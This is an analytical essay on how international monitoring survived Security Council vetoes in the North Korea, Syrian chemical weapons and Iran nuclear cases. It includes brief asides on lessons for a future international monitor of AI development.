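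Other former panel members told VOA that the loss was smaller than it looked. Alastair Morgan pointed out that the Council would not act on the team's recommendations, but had long ignored the panel's as well. George Lopez called the team "a second-best solution" that could earn legitimacy through good, transparent reports. Katsuhisa Furukawa argued that banks in uncooperative countries could not ignore the team, because the United States, the EU or Japan could sanction those banks. If Furukawa is right, the team's influence comes from its members' financial power and does not require UN authority. If the members of an AI monitor controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could apply similar pressure, though it would work less well on a state that made its own.

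Some readers may not notice the missing mandate at all. Greig describes the team's findings as a UN report.

In their statement on the third report, which Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026) reproduces, the team's members again asked the Security Council to restore the UN panel "in the same strength and structure". That structure had allowed Russian and Chinese experts to remove findings. The members may think a UN mandate is worth having even if that happens again, or they may be asking for something they know Russia would veto.

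None of these replies addresses the fact that the governments supplying the evidence also decide what it proves. Most of them arm Ukraine, so they have an interest in publicising Russia's misconduct. The UN panel also depended on Western intelligence, but people outside those governments checked it first. When Laos denies that a company exists, no neutral body can settle the question. The best remedy so far has been evidence that others can examine for themselves, such as missile parts, ship movements and cryptocurrency transactions.

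### Whether evasion grew after the panel closed

A June 2026 report by the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, and the British research group Data Desk is the most direct attempt to show that sanctioned trade grew after the panel ended. The groups counted large ships visible in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found that the number rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Ship-tracking data also showed sanctioned vessels making up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. The Citizens' Alliance says the trade has accelerated since Russia's veto in March 2024.

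The comparison between 2019 and 2025 cannot establish that. The panel was still working for more than four of the years in between, and North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic and later reopened them. A yearly series with a clear break in 2024 would be much stronger evidence. The count also includes every cargo ship that could carry other goods, and the same ship may appear in many images. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, which would fill fewer than forty large bulk carriers. The Alliance calls that figure a "bare minimum", but even several times as much coal would account for only a small share of the sightings.

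Other measures are just as hard to interpret. The panel estimated in March 2024 that more than 100,000 North Koreans were working in about 40 countries. The top of the team's later range is about the same, in fewer than half as many countries, but the two bodies may have counted differently. Cryptocurrency theft in 2025 exceeded $2 billion, according to the US figures in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Without the Bybit theft, the total would probably have been lower than in 2024.

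Evasion was also widespread while the panel existed. The panel had reported breaches of the oil cap every year since 2018, and the arms shipments to Russia began in September 2023, seven months before it closed. Russia's need for ammunition and its June 2024 defence treaty with North Korea would probably have increased the arms trade even with UN experts watching. The panel's closure may have made banks and shipping firms less careful, but no one has measured that effect. In October 2026 a North Korean spokesperson taunted the West for being unable to prove that its sanctions work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). This is harder to prove without the panel, because no one now regularly publishes figures that cover the whole range of sanctions and can be compared with those from before 2024.

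## Syria: chemical weapons investigations after a Russian veto

In November 2017 Russia used its veto to end an international investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The governments that wanted the work to continue also belonged to the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted to give the task to OPCW staff. A third body, created by the UN General Assembly in 2016, was already collecting evidence for prosecutors.

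The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that had 193 members in 2018. Syria joined in 2013 and agreed to hand over its stockpile, under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reports of chemical attacks continued, and the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission. Its role was only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics.

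### The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017

The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN and the OPCW ran together. The JIM's job was to name the people, groups or governments behind the attacks. Russia and the United States both supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Like the North Korea panel, the JIM needed the Council to keep renewing its mandate.

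The JIM blamed both sides in the war. It held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for an attack with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also found that Islamic State had used chemical weapons at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision that set up the JIM's successor, lists these findings.

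Russia first vetoed the JIM's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM reported on Khan Shaykhun. Eleven members voted for renewal, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia argued that the Council should read the report before deciding. When the report came out, Russia rejected its findings and demanded substantial reform of the JIM. On 16 November, two rival drafts to extend the JIM by twelve months failed. Japan then proposed an extension, which its delegate told the UN Security Council on 17 November would allow for further discussion. Russia vetoed that too, and the JIM closed.

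Russia's criticism had some basis, since the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. But Russia had voted to renew the JIM in November 2016, after the JIM had already blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks. The sarin finding was probably harder for Russia to accept because Syria had supposedly given up its sarin under a deal Russia helped arrange, whereas chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical.

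The JIM had been the only international body dedicated to naming the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria could still assign blame, but chemical weapons were only part of its work. In April 2018 an attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

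### How a two-thirds vote replaced the JIM

Eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela objected, but a third of the members can convene a special session. Britain and thirty co-sponsors proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators.

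Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference first tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If members have not reached consensus when a matter comes up for decision, the chair must postpone any vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. If there is still no consensus, the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting".

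On 27 June 2018, 82 countries voted for the British proposal, 24 voted against and 26 abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Abstentions did not count, so the majority was 82 out of 106, or 77 per cent. If they had counted, it would have been 82 out of 132, or 62 per cent, and the proposal would have failed. It would also have failed if 18 of the 26 abstainers had voted against it.

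Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa were among the countries that voted against. Either Russia or China could have vetoed the same text in the Security Council. Five countries proposed amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes.

The new mandate had no end date, but it was narrow. The staff could investigate only attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or judged likely and that the JIM had not already reported on. Outside Syria, the OPCW may help to identify perpetrators only when the country where the attack took place asks it to, which a government that had gassed its own citizens would be unlikely to do.

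### Whether the treaty allowed it

Russia mainly objected that the treaty gave no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame. After the vote, Russia's delegate said that only an amendment under Article XV could add that power (OPCW, 2018). Russia could have blocked an amendment by itself, because a single vote against a proposal at an amendment conference defeats it.

Russia also argued that coercive measures against states, including attribution, belong to the Security Council. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that only the Council could legitimately restore an attribution body, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Russia later added that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That is true but does not affect the decision's validity, since the treaty requires only that a majority of members attend.

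Alexander Orakhelashvili, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, made a more developed case against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the opcw's Conference of States Parties* (2020). He starts from a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that correct voting procedure does not prove that an organisation had the power to take the decision. He concedes that the treaty defines the OPCW's tasks broadly, but argues that its verification work does not include attribution. In his view, verification is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons and has declared them truthfully, while attribution is about what a state did in a particular conflict.

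The sponsors based their reply on the treaty's text, which lets the Conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope and requires it to review compliance, and using chemical weapons is the most serious breach. The decision also cites the treaty's verification annex, which requires investigators of alleged use to report any information that might help identify the weapons' origin. That requirement weakens Orakhelashvili's claim that verification concerns only possession, but it does not settle the dispute, because knowing where a weapon came from is not quite the same as knowing who dropped it.

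The team's limited role answers part of Russia's second argument. The team establishes facts, but it cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty, and it imposes no penalties. No international court has ruled on the dispute. Russia said in July 2018 that it would "never recognise" the OPCW's new role, according to a statement on the OPCW website, but it did not leave the organisation.

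### The disputes over money and seats

The opponents next tried to stop the funding. The OPCW's budget goes first to its 41-member Executive Council, which has a stricter voting rule than the Conference. A proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In October 2018, the budget that included the new investigations received 27 votes, one short of the number required.

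| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of yes and no votes in favour | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, October 2017: renew the JIM | 11 | 2 | 2 | 85% | Nine votes and no veto | Failed |
| OPCW Conference, June 2018: assign the task to OPCW staff | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | Two-thirds of yes and no votes | Passed |
| OPCW Executive Council, October 2018: approve the budget | 27 | 5 | 8 | 84% | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Failed |
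| OPCW Conference, November 2018: approve the budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% | Two-thirds of yes and no votes | Passed |

The two proposals that failed had larger majorities, counting only yes and no votes, than the two that passed. The budget could go to the Conference only after a further vote in the Executive Council. CBW Events, which reports on chemical weapons meetings, gives the result as 29 in favour (one more than necessary), 3 against and 7 abstentions. At the Conference, China and Russia also proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, but only 30 countries supported it.

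Because the budget vote passed, every member, including Russia, had to help pay. The treaty divides the OPCW's costs using an adapted version of the UN's scale of contributions, and a member that owes two years' worth of contributions loses its vote. Orakhelashvili cites an OPCW report that still expected about €1.3 million of the team's costs for 2019 to come from voluntary contributions.

The OPCW also had to protect itself from spies. In April 2018, before the special session, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, and expelled them. The OPCW found no sign that the officers had obtained any information, but it asked its members for more money to spend on computer security.

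Russia then lost its seat on the Executive Council. Eastern Europe has five seats, and the whole Conference votes when the region cannot agree on candidates. EUobserver reported that Russia came last of four candidates for three seats in November 2023 and left the council for the first time in the organisation's history. It has run and lost every year since. It received 56 votes in 2024, according to 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*, and 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. In November 2026 it received 46 and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

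Russia's envoy complained after the latest vote that countries with shared military and political interests would now hold over a third of the Executive Council's seats, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). That share matters because 14 of the 41 members can block any substantive decision. The treaty says that one Eastern European seat should, as a rule, go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, and Russia could plausibly claim to be that country. Despite losing its seat, Russia keeps its vote in the Conference, where it has continued to oppose the investigations but has been unable to stop them.

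### What the OPCW's investigators found

The OPCW's new unit, the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), started work in June 2019, a year after the vote and nineteen months after the JIM closed. By January 2026 it had published five reports covering seven attacks. According to a count by SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the team attributed six of the attacks to Syrian government forces: three at Ltamenah in March 2017, and one each at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018. It attributed the seventh, at Marea in September 2015, to Islamic State.

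For one of the Ltamenah attacks, the team identified the type of aircraft, the brigade that flew it, the airbase it left from and the model of bomb that carried the sarin. Syria's government rejected the reports. It called the one on Saraqib "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

The OPCW's Kafr Zeita investigation, published in January 2026, shows how the team worked without reaching the scene. The Syrian government had refused the team entry and did not respond to its requests, although the treaty obliges members to cooperate. The main physical evidence was a gas cylinder that the Fact-Finding Mission had received in April 2017, six months after the attack, and that the OPCW had kept on its premises since. Laboratories examined the corrosion inside it, the paint and the remains of its brass valve for traces of chlorine.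 Specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder could have ended up where it lay.

The team also assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, including satellite images and videos whose location and authenticity it had checked. Syria's government had denied using chemical weapons, so the team considered whether someone had staged the attack by planting an old cylinder or filming people pretending to be ill. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder. The chlorine had injured 35 people whom the team could name.

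The investigation had weaknesses. It began more than seven years after the attack, and some witnesses struggled to remember details. Even after a new government offered full access, security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita. Its experts judged that such a late visit would probably have revealed little about who was responsible.

The penalties were modest. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. UN sanctions would have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

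### The General Assembly's evidence store

The third body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), prepares evidence for criminal courts. The General Assembly created it on 21 December 2016, by 105 votes to 15 with 52 abstentions. By then Russia had repeatedly vetoed action on Syria, including a 2014 draft resolution that would have referred the country to the International Criminal Court. The IIIM covers the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011, not only chemical attacks.

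The General Assembly set up the mechanism under its UN Charter powers to consider almost any matter within the UN's scope and to create subsidiary bodies. It told the mechanism to preserve and analyse evidence and to prepare files for courts that "have or may in the future have jurisdiction". The mechanism has no court of its own and charges no one, but that wording allowed it to begin work in 2017 on cases that no court could yet hear.

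Russia called the IIIM unlawful. In a letter to the UN in February 2017, it argued that preparing case files is a prosecutor's work, and that the Assembly could not give a subsidiary body powers the Assembly did not have. It also objected that the Assembly had acted without Syria's consent and while the Security Council was dealing with the conflict. Supporters replied that the IIIM could not compel anyone to do anything and that any prosecution would rest on the authority of a national or international court. The IIIM's position is stronger than the OPCW's because the IIIM makes no public finding of guilt.

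Voluntary contributions funded the IIIM at first, so it depended on a few donors, who could be accused of paying for prosecutions of their enemies. In 2020 the Assembly moved it to the regular UN budget, which every member must fund and no state can veto. But the IIIM is now subject to UN-wide spending cuts, and in 2025 it merged its work on detention crimes with its work on unlawful attacks as part of the UN80 reform programme, according to IIIM (2026).

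The IIIM organises and analyses the material in a central repository. Much of it comes from other organisations. The 2018 decision requires the OPCW to preserve its information on Syrian attacks and pass it on, so the investigators record who has handled each item and compile their files in a form that courts could use. Prosecutors can request material from the IIIM, but its terms of reference allow it to share evidence only with courts that offer a fair trial and would not impose the death penalty in the case.

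By early 2025 the IIIM had received 437 requests from 16 jurisdictions (IIIM, 2025). Some concerned the case at the International Court of Justice in which the Netherlands and Canada accuse Syria of torture. A year later the total was 544, from 17 jurisdictions. These figures show that prosecutors and governments want the IIIM's material, but they do not measure how often it has decided a case or separate chemical attacks from other crimes.

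### What changed after December 2024

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new government reversed his policy towards all the investigators. Two months later the OPCW's head visited Damascus with a member of the IIT, the first from the team to enter Syria, according to an OPCW (2026) progress report. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the team documents about Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

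In May 2026 the OPCW reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Years of work from outside the country had not led to such a discovery, but it came soon after inspectors gained access. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In October Syria said it had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to Jeles's report for the state news agency, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026).

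The IIIM also benefited from Assad's fall. It received more requests because prosecutors hoped to reach evidence and witnesses that had been inaccessible, according to its *Bulletin #13*. Syria's new foreign minister attended when the IIIM's head presented his 2025 report to the UN General Assembly. In 2026 the IIIM received its first authorisation connected with work inside Syria, and Syrian ministries have arrested thousands of suspects, according to its *General Assembly Briefing on Syria*. Syrian law has long allowed executions, so the rule on the death penalty may prevent the IIIM from helping the courts that now hold the most suspects.

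### What majority voting achieved without access

The OPCW's members created an investigator over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, which the Council itself could not do. They also made those two countries help pay for it and kept it going for more than seven years. To stop it, Russia would have needed more than a third of the votes, not counting abstentions.

However, the IIT succeeded from outside Syria partly because chemical attacks leave evidence that a government cannot fully control. Survivors flee abroad, bystanders film the attacks, and someone can carry a cylinder across a border. A hidden stockpile leaves much less evidence. In June 2018 the OPCW's members inferred from Syria's continued use of chemical weapons that it must have kept some undeclared, but inspectors found them only after its government fell.

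An AI monitor would face both kinds of problem. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would hold evidence that investigators could examine without the developer's consent. A secret training run would be more like the stockpile, because most of the evidence would be inside a building that the host government controls. A body like the IIIM could store shipping records or a whistleblower's files until inspectors gained entry, but by then the operator might have erased the model and its logs.

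Majority voting also has to be in the treaty before the dispute begins. Russia and China accepted the OPCW's rules in the 1990s, about twenty years before those rules worked against them. The United States and China would negotiate an AI treaty knowing about the 2018 vote, and might insist on consensus, or on a majority of all members instead of those voting. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 193 members, the British proposal would have needed 129 votes, 47 more than it received.

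## Iran: sanctions restored without a vote, a vetoed panel and excluded inspectors

On the evening of 27 September 2025, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force without the Security Council voting to impose them. Russia and China opposed their return, and either could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution. A year later both countries vetoed the panel of experts that should have monitored the sanctions. The IAEA, which no state can close with a veto, kept its mandate throughout but lost access to the uranium it most needed to measure.

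The Council first imposed the sanctions in 2006 because of Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed their agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in resolution 2231. The resolution lifted the sanctions and included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback.

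### How snapback turned the veto around

The procedure had five steps, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025):

1. A participant in the deal that believed another was in "significant non-performance" took the complaint to the deal's own dispute process, which had up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
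3. Any Council member could then propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody had done so after ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. The Council voted on the draft, which needed nine votes and no veto.
5. If no such resolution had passed by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions applied again automatically.

When the Council rejects an ordinary sanctions resolution, nothing changes, so a veto protects the country the sanctions would target. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to keep Iran's sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned if the vote failed. France, Britain or the United States could therefore restore them with one veto, even if the other fourteen members wanted the relief to continue. A Russian or Chinese veto would have had the same result. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so it needed either a permanent member to veto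 the relief or fewer than nine members to vote for it.

Russia and China accepted this in 2015 for a limited time. If nobody had triggered snapback by 18 October 2025, the Council would have stopped considering Iran's nuclear programme and the procedure would have expired.

The accusing state also had to prove very little. Britain's delegate told the Council that a participant only had to notify it of what the participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The IAEA did not have to confirm the breach first. This made the procedure hard to block, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether a state had used it properly. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council ignored the attempt because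 they no longer considered the United States a participant.

### The votes of September 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits after the United States withdrew in 2018. It enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent and weapons-grade is roughly 90 per cent. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain notified the Council in a letter that cited Iran's removal of IAEA monitoring measures and its stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the limit. They wanted the process to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

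The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. Russia said that Iran had shown flexibility and that the Europeans had gone back on their offer. But the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but voted against extending the relief because it saw no concrete, time-bound steps.

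South Korea held the Council presidency in September, so it had to submit the draft that would continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short, so it failed without a veto. Security Council Report had expected the United States to veto it if it received nine votes in favour. The vote therefore did not test the harder case, in which most of the Council wants to continue the relief and one permanent member restores the sanctions alone.

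A week later China and Russia proposed extending the 2015 arrangements by six months, to 18 April 2026. The members split the same way as before (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). France's delegate said Iran had not met even the "minimal demand" of resuming cooperation with inspectors and disclosing the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The sanctions returned the following evening.

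### Why Russia and China reject the result

Russia and China supported Iran's argument that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so lost the right to use its procedures. Russia added that the Europeans had not completed the dispute process. After the second vote, Russia's delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." In June 2026, China's delegate said the Council had "never reached a consensus" on the use of snapback, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*.

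China's point is weak, because the negotiators designed snapback to work without consensus. Russia's complaint about the dispute process is more serious. The Europeans had started that process in January 2020 and then suspended it, and resolution 2231 did not assign any court to decide whether that was enough. The UN Secretariat accepted that the sanctions had returned, a position Russia called "erroneous and unlawful".

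Russia also argues that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the older sanctions resolutions had lost their force in 2015. This depends on its first argument, because the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue on that date only if nobody had triggered snapback. If the European notification was valid, the sanctions had already returned three weeks before the expiry date.

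Both countries, which are permanent members with close ties to Iran, say the sanctions restored by the automatic procedure do not bind them. The United States accuses Russia of breaking them. In remarks carried by a VOA editorial, its ambassador Tammy Bruce said that Russia had repeatedly bought short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and had supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026. A working panel of experts could have investigated both claims.

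### How two members stalled the restored committee

Snapback also revived the committee that oversees the sanctions, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it. The committee has no fixed term, so Russia and China could not let it expire. But it decides by consensus, and they used that rule to stop most of its work.

The committee had not met by June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The UN's political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, had proposed eight people for the panel of experts, and the United States had proposed an update to the sanctions list. The committee approved neither, apparently because Russia and China objected. They also objected to the committee's draft reports to the Council in March and June.

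The committee handled thirteen requests to exempt money from the asset freeze. Russia and China did not object to any of them, but wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. They had little reason to block exemptions, which only loosened sanctions they already rejected, but agreeing to a report would have meant accepting that the committee existed.

The other members could still discuss Iran in public. When Russia challenged the agenda in March, eleven members voted to go ahead, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The vote was procedural, so Russia and China could not veto the meeting. The Council met again in June after Russia made the same objection. Without experts or an agreed report, though, members relied mostly on information from their own governments.

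The dispute also affected sanctions unrelated to Iran. The Council allocates its committee chairs as a package, and disagreement over the Iran committee helped delay them all for a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The United States also seems to have contributed to the delay by opposing Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In the meantime, the Council's monthly presidents handled urgent committee business.

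### The veto of 17 September 2026

The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. The United States drafted a resolution to extend it for a year, and the Council voted on 17 September. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said that the experts would have exposed Iran's banned dealings with other countries, and that Russia and China wanted to suppress reports implicating them. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the extension had no legal basis because snapback had never taken effect. He said Russia and China had urged the United States not to force a vote. China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against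 Iran in the midst of negotiations", as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports.

Russia had consistently rejected the Iran panel on legal grounds since the day the sanctions returned, whereas it had voted for the North Korea panel for years before ending it in 2024. It could also have had the motive that Locetta described, since an independent panel might have reported on Russia's arms trade with Iran.

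The veto changed little in practice because the panel had never had any members. Two days of votes in September 2025 had formally restored its mandate, but appointments were then blocked for a year. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had told RFE/RL in 2025 that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate the panel, which they were unable to do.

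The General Assembly held its debate on 1 October, the tenth working day after the veto and the last the rules allowed. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said the vetoes meant the panel would no longer operate, but that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that, after the Security Council vote, the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel and concentrate on getting a committee chair and updating the sanctions list. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press suggested that Western governments might set up their own monitoring team, as they had for North Korea.

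### Why the sanctions returned and the monitors did not

Snapback brought back the sanctions, the committee and the panel together, but each kept the voting and expiry rules it had before 2015.

| | Fixed term | What it needed after September 2025 | Position when the panel expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | None | No further vote | In force, though Russia and China deny it |
| Committee | None | Consensus of all fifteen members | Most members recognise it, but it has no agreed chair |
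| Panel of experts | One year | Appointment of its members, then renewal by the Council | Expired without ever having members |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1929* (2010) asked the Secretary-General to create the panel, a group of up to eight experts, "for an initial period of one year", so the Council had to keep renewing it. The last renewal before the nuclear deal, in the Council's *Resolution 2224* (2015), would have run until July 2016. When snapback revived these arrangements, the panel again had a one-year limit, and its supporters again needed Russia and China not to veto an extension.

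The appointment process was a separate weakness. Resolution 1929 required the Secretary-General to create the panel "in consultation with" the committee, which does not appear to require the committee's consent. But when António Guterres proposed names, the committee did not approve them, and the seats stayed empty. Russia had tried and failed in 2023 to write a consent requirement into the North Korea panel's mandate, but in Iran's case it and China got the same effect without changing the text.

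The 2015 negotiators could have closed both gaps by agreeing that a revived panel would continue until the Council voted to close it, and that experts from a list agreed in advance would take up their posts automatically. Russia and China might have refused these terms, but they did agree to give up their ability to protect Iran from sanctions, which seems a larger concession than accepting eight investigators. An AI agreement with an automatic penalty would also need to make the return of its inspectors automatic.

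### The IAEA's majority rule

Unlike the panel, the IAEA does not need its mandate renewed. It has worked since 1957 under its own treaty, the Statute, which has no expiry date. Its 35-member Board of Governors takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting and sets the budget by a two-thirds majority. No member has a veto. Russia and China usually sit on the board, but they cannot by themselves close the agency, stop it from reporting or keep a subject off the agenda.

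The inspectors' right to enter Iran comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which Iran accepted permanent checks on its nuclear material. These obligations existed before the 2015 deal and did not end with it. The deal added further monitoring, which Iran started to cut back after the American withdrawal. France told the Council in 2025 that the restrictions had made inspectors lose their "continuity of knowledge" about large parts of the programme. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it, kept with cameras, seals and repeated measurements. After a gap, inspectors may have to reconstruct the missing period from an operator's records, which they cannot fully trust.

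On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had failed to explain nuclear material at several undeclared locations. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Majority voting had protected the agency's power to reach a finding, but it could not get inspectors into the sites.

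### What inspectors could verify by late 2026

The Cairo agreement of September 2025 did not restore normal inspections. Under its reported terms, Iran would first submit an account of its highly enriched uranium and then negotiate a new way of inspecting its facilities. Its Supreme National Security Council would apparently approve access. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in 2025, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

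In November 2025 the board demanded immediate access and an account of the uranium, according to Iran International (2025). Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void. In *We call on Iran to urgently lift its restrictions*, a British statement to the Security Council, Young said Iran had by then restricted access for more than six months, including at the sites of greatest concern. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second round of strikes. A ceasefire followed in April, but the war was still unresolved in September.

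The IAEA estimates that in June 2025, just before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 1 October 2026 MacIntosh told the General Assembly that the IAEA could not verify the stockpile's size, composition or location, and that Iran was denying inspectors access to key facilities. The uranium could be under rubble, in tunnels or elsewhere.

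Satellites can show damage at a site or trucks outside a tunnel, but they cannot measure how much uranium is in a container or how far Iran has enriched it. The agency could still publish reports and its board could still vote, but both had to rely on a measurement more than fifteen months old. Neither the Council's sanctions nor the board's demands had persuaded Iran to provide a new one.

Verification failed partly because of the June 2025 attacks, and not only because of Iran's conduct. Before the attacks, inspectors were regularly measuring Iran's declared enriched uranium, even though they had lost other kinds of access. The attacks damaged the places where they did so and made it much harder to know what had survived. Even a fully cooperative Iran would have needed time to make the sites safe and recover the material, though that does not explain why it refused to disclose where the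 uranium was.

### The dispute over the agency's findings and the attacks

Iran accused the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, of making the agency a partner in an unjust war. The agency's board had condemned Iran one day before Israel attacked. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the attack partly by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, a number consistent with what inspectors had reported in May. In the view of Iranian officials, Iran had given its enemies an argument for bombing it by letting inspectors measure its uranium.

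Grossi replied that the agency's report could hardly be a basis for military action, which he said was a political decision. He told CNN on 17 June that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The agency's May report had found no credible sign of an ongoing, undeclared weapons programme, although it said the agency could not confirm that all the work was peaceful because of Iran's lack of cooperation. Netanyahu's further claim that Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons came from Israel, not from the IAEA.

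Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to attack in April 2025, so the board's vote did not set the operation in motion, despite the timing. The vote may still have made the attack easier to defend in public. The resolution did not authorise force, and the board did not refer Iran to the Security Council that day.

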